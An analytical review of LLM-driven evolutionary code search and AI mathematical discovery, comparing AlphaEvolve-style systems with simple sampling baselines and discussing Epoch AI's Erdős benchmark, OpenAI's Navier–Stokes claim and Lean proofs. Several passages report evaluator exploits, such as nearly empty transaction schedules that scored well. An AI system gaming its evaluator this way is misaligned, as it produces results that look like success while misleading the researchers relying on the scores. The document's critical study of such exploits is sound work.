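The announcement quotes many early customers. FM Logistic reports a 10.4 per cent improvement in warehouse routing over an already highly optimised method, which cuts staff travel by more than 15,000 km. Klarna says it doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after exploring nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. These companies know their own workloads and can presumably tell whether a program has helped. But Google chose the statements to promote a product, and a customer whose search failed would probably not have been quoted.

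The May list reports a 10 per cent gain in accuracy for the advertising company WPP, but WPP's statement in July gives 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the use. Researchers at Old Dominion University say that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a mortality model from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature", but the underlying language model may well have been trained on it.

### Independent experiments at Berkeley

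For *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the approach to 11 problems in computer systems using open-source tools, mostly OpenEvolve. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost no more than $20. These figures exclude the work of preparing the prompt and the evaluator, which typically took from a few hours to a few days.

One case study concerns scheduling jobs on spot instances, which are cheap but can be interrupted. A job has to finish by a deadline, and every move to a new machine requires set-up time. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with a steady schedule. When the job falls behind, the policy takes any spot machine on offer, even one that will soon disappear, so set-up can use up most of the time gained. The evolved policy tracks how stable the supply of spot machines has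 been and, if there is time to spare, waits for one that is likely to last. It saved 7 per cent more than Uniform Progress on average and up to 16.7 per cent more on a single record of past availability.

The search used 30 per cent of these records for feedback, and Cheng and colleagues report results on "the full evaluation set". If that set includes the 30 per cent, the average partly reflects data the search had already used.

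A second case study involves language models made up of many smaller networks, called experts, spread over several graphics processors. Some experts get more work than others, so a balancing program copies the busy ones and redistributes the experts as demand changes. An open-source program took about 540 milliseconds to do this, and an unpublished one from a leading AI company took 19.6 milliseconds. The evolved program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well.

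Much of the speed comes from a zigzag pattern. Suppose eight experts have loads from 8 down to 1 and there are four processors. The program assigns the first four experts to the processors from left to right and the next four from right to left. Each processor gets a total load of 9 (8 + 1, 7 + 2, 6 + 3 and 5 + 4), and the program never has to search for the least busy one. The company's program used the same idea, but it was never public, so it probably wasn't in the language model's training data.

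Other searches achieved less. On the task of sending data between cloud regions, the search only rediscovered the published method. On a task of compressing a language model's weights, it adjusted the numbers in a hand-written rule but didn't find a better rule. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The expert-balancing program is five times as fast as the company's according to the text, but twice as fast according to the summary table. The gain in transaction scheduling is given as 34 per cent in one place and 20 per cent in another.

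### Which problems suit the method

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the change is confined to a small piece of code, such as a scheduler, a cache manager or a load balancer. It does less well on protocols that many machines follow together, where a change in one component affects how the others must behave.

The evaluator must also check whether a new program still does the same job. This is easy for a load balancer, because any copy of a service can answer a request. It is much harder for a database query, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary query plans always return the same answer. Evaluation must also be fast and cheap. A search may need hundreds or thousands of evaluations, and if each takes hours and costs hundreds of dollars, the total could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Cheng and colleagues consider the method less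 useful for problems that standard optimisation software can solve directly.

Google's scheduler fits this description closely. The scheduling function is a few lines long, it can't break anything, and a simulator can score it. Engineers could also make progress by hand on problems that meet these conditions if they had the time, which helps explain why many of the gains are moderate improvements to existing rules.

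### Other workloads

Novikov and colleagues describe the scheduling function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. A company whose jobs need a different mix of memory and processors might gain less from it, or nothing. The Berkeley programs have mostly run in simulators. The simulator for expert balancing is 168 lines long and uses requests from two datasets, so it can't capture everything that happens on a real cluster.

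This matters less if a company can repeat the search on its own data. At $20 a run, it could evolve a new rule whenever its workload changes, and the rule wouldn't have to work anywhere else. Only the method would carry over, and the main expense would be building an evaluator that reflects the company's own system.

### Typical runs and unreported failures

Unreported failures do little to weaken the scheduler result, because Google tested the chosen function on new data and measured it again in use. But they prevent readers from working out how often a new project would succeed. The 2025 white paper reports gains on all four of its engineering problems, which include speeding up kernels and improving a chip circuit for AI models, and Google describes the May 2026 list as a selection. Neither source shows how many problems Google tried.

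A second Berkeley paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of a typical run because it reports averages. The researchers tested three search systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, which revises programs in response to written feedback) with two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran each of the six combinations three times on ten tasks, with 100 iterations per run.

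| Task | Human-designed solution | Range of the six averages | Averages that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing network measurements | 0.822 | 0.850–0.954 | 6 |
| Placing models on processors | 21.9 | 26.2–26.3 | 6 |
| Reordering tables | 0.692 | 0.710–0.729 | 6 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 3,616–4,239 | 6 |
| Spot instances, several regions (cost) | 92.3 | 79.5–81.5 | 6 |
| Network congestion | 69.0 | 69.0–115.2 | 5 |
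| Spot instances, one region (cost) | 101.7 | 95.7–112.7 | 2 |
| Expert balancing | 0.127 | 0.118–0.134 | 1 |
| Data transfer between clouds (cost) | 626 | 690–955 | 0 |
| Team of AI agents | 0.380 | 0.188–0.333 | 0 |

Lower is better in the three rows marked "cost". Of the 60 averages, 38 beat the human-designed solution, 4 equal it and 18 are worse. That is a good record for searches that cost at most $30 each, but the human-designed solution was a weaker baseline in two of the tasks where every average beat it. No one had published a policy for spot instances in several regions, so the researchers adapted one made for a single region. In transaction scheduling, the human-designed solution was meant to work without advance information that the evolved programs could use. Oved and colleagues also later found evaluator exploits on several of the same tasks, which is another reason for caution.

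The paper's headline results look better than its averages. ShinkaEvolve produced an expert-balancing program that runs 13 times as fast as the AI company's, but its average score on that task is lower than the human-designed solution's, whichever of the two models it uses. The summary lists a 7 per cent improvement for the team of AI agents, although all six averages are worse than the human result.

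Human hints also contributed to some of the gains. Cheng and colleagues present one expert-balancing program as an example of a model borrowing from a distant field, because it uses Hamilton's method, an 18th-century way of allocating seats in the US Congress. In their experiment with hints, a search on the same task stalled after 12 iterations and reached Hamilton's method after the researchers suggested proportional allocation. On the cloud-transfer task, suggesting that destinations share a route raised the score by 48 per cent, while a search without the hint made no further progress. In transaction scheduling, however, advice about batching led the search towards worse designs.

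The October paper classifies the causes of failed attempts, using 420 records judged by a language model. About a third of the failures were programs that crashed, didn't fit the evaluator or ran out of resources. In roughly half, the programs ran but the search stopped making progress, for example because it kept renaming variables. Cheng and colleagues call their October results a lower bound on what these tools can do, since different students ran the searches without much tuning. That is reasonable as a claim about the best achievable result, but someone planning a single run should expect results closer to the December averages.

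## How much of the success is due to evolution

The only evolutionary part of a system such as AlphaEvolve is its procedure for building on earlier programs. The system also includes a language model, a human-written prompt, an evaluator and a large amount of computing. The FunSearch team found that random mutations could not replace the language model. Other researchers have since tested how well the model does without evolution.

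Tests of how much evolution contributes remove different amounts of the evolutionary search. Independent sampling removes all of it. A slightly richer search shows the model some earlier programs without favouring the good ones, and hill climbing builds on the best program so far but keeps no archive. The choice of comparison matters because a system might benefit a lot from building on its best program and not at all from its archive.

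### AlphaEvolve's ablations

An ablation removes one component of a system to see how much worse the system does. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks, finding short tensor decompositions for matrix multiplication and lower bounds on kissing numbers. They ran each version with three different random seeds.

In the "no evolution" version, the model could propose edits until the compute budget ran out, but it always started from the same initial program and never built on an earlier edit. Another version left the background material out of the prompt. On tensor decomposition, the team also tried using a single small model, switching off the evolution of prompt instructions, and letting the model change only the loss function (the quantity the program minimises) instead of the whole file. Every change made the results worse, and Novikov and colleagues call each component's contribution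 significant.

This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helped on these two tasks. But the "no evolution" version removes memory, selection and the archive at once, so hill climbing might have done just as well as the full system. AlphaEvolve had also set records on both tasks, and evolution may matter less on tasks where AlphaEvolve had not.

### Two baselines without selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first, independent sampling, generates 2,000 programs per problem independently of one another. The second, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, and adds them to the prompt for the next 20. It does this for ten generations and then starts again.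 Neither method selects for higher scores except when choosing the final answer.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used the same prompt, which contained little advice. The autocorrelation and uncertainty problems in the table involve finding a function that gives a better constant in an inequality.

| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
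|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
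| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied it on two. Sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. Both simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they are easier to run in parallel.

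The counts are less certain than they look, because Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. In a separate test with a similarly sparse prompt, it found its best circle packing in only one of three runs. The models also differed slightly, since the baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with two cheaper Gemini 2.5 models. Poor handling of ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to explain the results, though. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve. One of the system's developers helped with the runs, and the researchers adjusted its settings because the defaults were not competitive.

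Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems. This comparison is weaker because AlphaEvolve used the older Gemini 2.0 models and probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

The kissing number is the clearest exception. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while none of the $20 methods got past 438. The gap could be due to AlphaEvolve's budget or prompt rather than evolution, but AlphaEvolve's ablation suggests that evolution helped on this problem too. Sequential sampling did no better than independent sampling here, so showing the model earlier programs was not enough.

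The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from a programming benchmark, where each method could write only 50 programs per problem. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling did so in only two. Programs written in one go almost never ran in the competitions, so the researchers added a debugging step to both simple methods. The scores for designing agent scaffolds were too noisy to separate the methods.

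### What a proposal costs

Researchers usually give evolution and independent sampling the same number of attempts. Oved and colleagues consider this unfair to sampling, because an evolutionary prompt contains the program being edited and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run. In their 600 runs, the average proposal used 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve, including retries and any extra calls the system made to steer the search. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On average over the five tasks, a proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as a sample.

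Forty million tokens is enough for about 1,430 proposals from evolutionary search, or seven runs of 200, at an average of 28,000 tokens per proposal. It is also enough for about 8,150 independent samples at 4,900 tokens each. If both methods made 1,430 attempts, sampling would use 7 million tokens and evolutionary search 40 million. The number of proposals also depends on the evolutionary system, with about 1,740 from OpenEvolve and 1,180 from AdaEvolve for the same 40 million tokens.

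Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal tokens for evolution and sampling, after removing evaluator exploits such as the nearly empty transaction schedules. Evolution's lead was at most 5 per cent in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system, and sampling was marginally ahead in one of those 12. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent.

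Measuring the budget in tokens instead of proposals accounts for little of this. With equal numbers of proposals and the exploits removed, evolution's lead was already 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations. Switching to equal numbers of tokens cut its average lead only from 9 to 7 per cent. Extra samples used few tokens but helped little, because sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks.

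Oved and colleagues' comparison of evolution with sampling probably understates what evolution can do. It ended when the 8,000 samples for each task ran out, at between 28 and 48 million tokens. By then it had used only about a fifth of the evolutionary search data, and the evolutionary scores were still rising. Oved and colleagues therefore say that this cutoff favours sampling, and they treat evolution's leads as lower bounds.

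A small percentage can also hide a large difference. On circle packing, EvoX and AdaEvolve beat 8,000 independent samples by about 4 per cent, which is also about the gap between a crude grid of 26 circles, which scores 2.541, and the record of about 2.636. If the evolutionary runs came close to the record, as the best of them did, then the independent samples produced nothing much better than the grid.

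The results also depend on the model. The next table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling, when both use the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gemini-2.5-flash | Gain from the last doubling of samples (gpt-5-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested | 1.37% |
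| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested | 0.00% |
| Cloudcast (data transfer) | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 | 3.63% |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 | 0.44% |
| PRISM (serving language models) | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 | 0.38% |

With gemini-2.5-flash, evolution won by 30 per cent on average, and its lead on Cloudcast was more than 50 per cent, compared with almost nothing with gpt-5-mini. The headline result of 12 out of 15 therefore applies to gpt-5-mini on these tasks, and the count could be quite different with another model.

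### Many short runs or a few long ones

A search can also stop early and start again. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to divide a fixed number of proposals between separate runs and iterations within each run. It used the same five tasks and three systems, with up to 40 runs of 200 iterations.

The ranking of the systems changed with the number of runs. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve averaged 0.0304 in a single run and EvoX 0.0296, but with the best of 40 runs, EvoX led by 0.0352 to 0.0350. More runs also helped a lot on circle packing, where OpenEvolve averaged 2.547 in a single run but reached 2.623 with 40. Running each system only once can therefore rank them wrongly, which is another reason for caution about the single ShinkaEvolve runs.

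The best way to split the budget between runs and iterations also seemed to vary. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. But going from one run to 40 raised either system's PRISM score by less than 0.1 per cent, so the split hardly matters there. AdaEvolve's best result on transaction scheduling needed only 40 iterations per run, but the program that produced it was an exploit. On Cloudcast, where scores varied more, all three systems did best with five to seven runs of 114 to 162 iterations.

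Oved and colleagues recommend reporting results for many combinations of runs and iterations. Researchers can find the best way to divide the budget with this protocol only after completing the full set of runs, so they can't use it to decide how to divide the budget on a new problem.

### Whether the search needs an archive

Evolution could help simply because the model gets to edit a good program. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested a method that stores only the best program so far. In its main version, the model writes 512 separate edits of that program. The best edit replaces the stored program if it scores at least as high, and the process repeats. Their control, repeated sampling, always edits the original program, as in AlphaEvolve's "no evolution" version. The researchers gave both methods the same number of model outputs and ran each three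 times per task.

On circle packing, only versions of hill sampling reached the top score. Hill sampling also did best on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, although repeated sampling had a high average. On sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly. Beck and colleagues used a different model for each problem, so the differences in results between problems could partly be due to the models.

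Hill sampling's best results compare well with those of far more complicated systems. With gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, it matched the best published circle packing to eight decimal places in under five hours on eight graphics processors. On the minimum overlap problem it reached 0.380898, better than AlphaEvolve's bound but worse than TTT-Discover's. However, the other systems' scores come from published work with different models and budgets, so the comparison doesn't show what an archive would have added to the same search.

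In ShinkaEvolve, by contrast, hill climbing soon levelled off. The number of edits per round may explain the difference. A search that tries 512 edits to the same program before moving on has many chances to find a rare good one, whereas a search that makes a few hundred proposals in total depends more on choosing varied parents.

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested the archive more directly. A harness here is the code that chooses which earlier programs to build on and how to spend the budget. They started from hill climbing and added the components of OpenEvolve one at a time, and did the same with the components of TTT-Discover's search, leaving out its weight updates. They compared 30 harnesses on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs.

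The best of five runs with each harness was compared with the best of five hill-climbing runs, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 30 or 100, to see how often hill climbing would have done as well by luck. No harness was reliably better than hill climbing across the 12 combinations of model and problem. A larger archive gave no significant gain on its own. Occasionally choosing a parent from the whole history helped in some combinations and hurt in others. The full OpenEvolve design, with islands and MAP-Elites, often did worse than simpler versions.

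These experiments used only 160 to 1,600 outputs per run. ThetaEvolve found that a larger archive helped more as computing increased, so the result may not hold for much longer searches. Still, someone planning a short search has little reason to assume that islands or niches will help.

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) argues for a better archive. LEVI first asks a model for several deliberately different programs and keeps even the weak ones, so that the archive starts with varied approaches. A small model then makes about 90 per cent of the edits. Occasionally, LEVI gives a larger model strong programs from different parts of the archive and asks it to propose something unlike any of them. The archive's niches filter out the small model's near-copies if they bring no gain.

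LEVI beat the best published scores on six of seven computer-systems tasks. Most tasks cost $4.50, compared with $15 to $30 for the earlier systems, which used GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The saving was smaller on transaction scheduling, which cost $12.50 compared with $20. Tanveer also reports that LEVI needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than other systems with the same model and budget.

LEVI's results don't necessarily conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues. OpenEvolve normally starts from one program, so its archive may contain many variations on one idea, while LEVI creates a varied set of programs before the search begins. The published runs that LEVI is compared with also used different models, starting programs and archives, so the saving can't be attributed to the archive alone.

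### Model, prompt, search space and computing time

The choice of model matters even without evolution. On circle packing, 2,000 independent samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a score of 2.632, while 8,000 from gpt-5-mini apparently stayed close to the score of the crude grid. The two experiments used different prompts, but the gap between their scores is about as large as the gain from evolution with gpt-5-mini.

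A model that is good at writing solutions is not always good at improving them. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning and bin packing. A model's score without evolution only partly predicted its final score. How often it improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B started with similar scores when planning a route through 60 cities. Gemini then made steady small gains, while Mistral kept proposing new routes without improving much.

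Part of this relationship is automatic, since a search that improves more often will usually end with a higher score. Zhang and colleagues tested it further by mixing models within a search to change how much the search refined existing solutions, and the results changed as they had predicted. These experiments all used older models, such as GPT-4o. The findings fit LEVI's division of labour, in which a cheap model does most of the editing.

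The prompt can matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in three runs out of three with its default prompt, which is full of expert hints, but in only one out of three with a sparse prompt. Gideoni and colleagues then gave the expert prompt to the two simple methods, and both did worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct their own system's usual mistakes. When only one system has a prompt tuned for it, differences in the results may therefore be partly due to the prompt.

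The search space limits every method in the same way. When Gideoni and colleagues capped each circle's radius at 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same lower score. Conversely, a better formulation of the uncertainty inequality improved all three methods' results more than searching within the old formulation had.

Some of the improvement comes from giving the candidate programs more computing time. Beck and colleagues found a particularly large improvement when they let each program run for 20 seconds instead of 5, and their best circle packing came from a run that allowed 100 seconds. The programs spend that time on ordinary numerical optimisation, so this gain does not come from the language model or the selection of parents.

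### Which tasks reward evolution

A simplified calculation helps explain why evolution is worthwhile on some tasks and not on others. Suppose a good program needs k separate improvements, and each attempt has a probability p of making any particular one. A program written from scratch contains all of them with probability pᵏ, so independent sampling needs about 1/pᵏ attempts. Evolution can keep each improvement while searching for the next, so it needs about k/p attempts. Each evolutionary attempt uses as many resources as 5.7 independent samples.

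| Improvements needed (k) | Chance of each (p) | Independent samples needed | Proposals needed | Cost of the proposals, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 10 | 10 | 57 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 100 | 20 | 114 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1,000 | 30 | 171 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 8 | 6 | 34 |

If a model has a one-in-ten chance of making each improvement, sampling whole programs from scratch takes fewer attempts than evolution when the task needs one improvement, about as many when it needs two, and far more when it needs three. If the model has an even chance of making each improvement, sampling is the better method. This might be why evolution had a larger lead with gemini-2.5-flash than with gpt-5-mini, though nobody has tested that explanation.

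The evidence broadly fits this account, although real improvements are not independent or equally likely. Oved and colleagues attribute evolution's lead on the Heilbronn problem to a long path of improvements, where editing a good program keeps producing better ones. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method took 15 mutations, which also fits, since a language model is unlikely to make that many useful changes in one attempt.

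The calculation also assumes that every improvement raises the score, so it doesn't apply when the evaluator gives no credit for partial progress or when a necessary change lowers the score at first, as with the crude circle grid. In the second case, a search that keeps an archive is more likely to succeed than hill climbing.

When further sampling barely improves the results, evolution may or may not help. On both PRISM and circle packing, doubling the number of samples from gpt-5-mini added less than half a per cent to the score. On PRISM, evolution did no better at the same cost, but on circle packing it found much better solutions. It is therefore safer to try several methods briefly. Gupta and colleagues found that early progress predicts the final score well enough to guide spending. They got better results by starting several harnesses, stopping the weak runs and giving the remaining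 budget to the stronger ones than by picking one harness at random and keeping it throughout.

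## Mathematical discovery without an evolving population

GPT-6 Pro produced the Ramsey colouring that Cremer obtained by working directly on the question, without an archive of programs or selection among them. It is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In the summer and autumn of 2026, reasoning models produced general proofs as well as constructions, including a claimed solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

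### How a reasoning agent works on a problem

AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtain their mathematical results. The research institute Epoch AI has published the complete agent behind its own benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The agent starts from a conjecture written in Lean. It can run Python and the algebra system SageMath, search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, pass parts of the problem to other agents, and keep notes. It then submits a proof or disproof of the conjecture. A separate program, Comparator, checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement from permitted axioms. The agent continues until a proof passes or it has used $300 or 72 hours.

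Suppose the conjecture is that four colours are enough to colour every network of a certain kind. The agent might first test all the small networks by computer, since a single one that needs five colours would disprove the conjecture. If it finds none, it might look for a theorem about similar networks, guess an intermediate statement (a lemma) that would imply the conjecture, and try to prove the lemma. If the proof fails, the agent can record why and try another lemma.

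An evolutionary search would score every candidate, but the reasoning agent gets only test results and error messages. Lean can identify a faulty step, but it doesn't score an unfinished proof. The model has to decide whether to repair an argument or abandon it, and a bad decision can use up the whole budget.

### Sixty-eight problems of Erdős

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, some of which turned out to be easy once anyone tried them, while others are central to whole subfields. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom selected for interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems in his online catalogue. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

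Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that across all attempts, including these, the model solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
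| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem, because 66 attempts used up their budgets without success. The two successful attempts cost $465 together. All attempts combined cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five solved problems. If that total includes the benchmark run, the three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each.

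These averages rightly include the failures, since nobody knew beforehand which problems the model could solve. But they leave out the cost of training the model, choosing the problems and writing them in Lean, as well as the time mathematicians will need to understand the solutions. They also don't show how much the results varied between problems. The model solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while 172 attempts at the unsolved problems produced no solutions. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have excluded them.

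The 3 per cent score may also understate how often the model can find a proof, because it had to write each one in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May 2026 an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof is 18 pages long, but the Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mainly because it has to derive from first principles a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

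By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release that month. The benchmark score therefore measures what one model achieved at $300 per problem, and other AI systems soon did much better.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth according to these equations. The alternative is a singularity, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

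On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* to have proved that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, while its energy stays finite. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow such a force.

OpenAI used an unreleased model and divided its agents into groups. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction) in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the new solution into their prompts. Later they used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

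The successful group of about 10,000 agents reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

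| | Evolutionary search | Epoch AI's single agent | OpenAI's groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a program and an evaluator | a conjecture in Lean | several versions of the problem |
| What it stores | programs and their scores | notes and drafts | messages and collected insights |
| Feedback | a score for every candidate | test results and Lean's errors | test results and other agents' messages |
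| What decides the next step | a selection rule | the model | the agents, with redirection by researchers |
| Usual result | a construction or a faster program | a proof or a counterexample | a proof or a counterexample |

Separate groups that occasionally exchange ideas resemble the islands of an evolutionary search, with migration between them. OpenAI's researchers also favoured what looked promising, which is similar to selection. But they passed on ideas in words and had no evaluator to rank unfinished proofs.

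The agents also had a human strategy to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to combine infinitely many smooth flows into one with a singularity, but the force that this required was not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining step was to make the force smooth, and both OpenAI and a competing team appear to have done so. The competing team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had used AI to solve related problems. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from his team's unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication.

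The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, a singularity with no outside force. Nobody else could fully check it, because the two had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on.

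### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American's finding that nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, a far simpler procedure than the one used for Navier–Stokes.

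OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 families and special cases for another 27 per cent. The full solutions number about 234, or roughly 6 per cent of the problems posed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computing, the cost per family would be about eleven times as high.

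OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Of the remaining 719, 300 (about 42 per cent) had Lean proofs of their main results, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The other 419 relied on ordinary written arguments.

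Mathematicians have confirmed only a small part of the rest. One of the main results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. One manuscript, accompanied by a Lean proof, claims that none has a real part above 7/8. A second gives the weaker limit of 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said on 22 October that he believed the second manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

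Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his view, and at the end of November it still gave the share with Lean proofs as about 42 per cent. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model succeeded mainly on the easier problems. Some of the problems were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself, and OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

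### What a Lean proof guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless Lean itself has a bug. This guarantee is very strong, however long the proof is. But the formal statement may not match the intended claim, as with the circuit of three CNOT gates. Even subtraction can cause a mismatch, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it calculates 2 − 3 as 0. Someone who forgets this could formalise the true claim that a − b is never 0 when a and b differ, and an AI system could then "disprove" it with a = 2 and b = 3.

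Epoch AI reduced this risk by taking 50 of its 68 formal statements from a public library and having Bloom review the ones its own software wrote. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements for OpenAI's manuscripts matched the original problems.

A formal proof can also differ from the paper published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to OpenAI's written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean code is therefore evidence for the theorem but does not show that the argument in the paper is sound.

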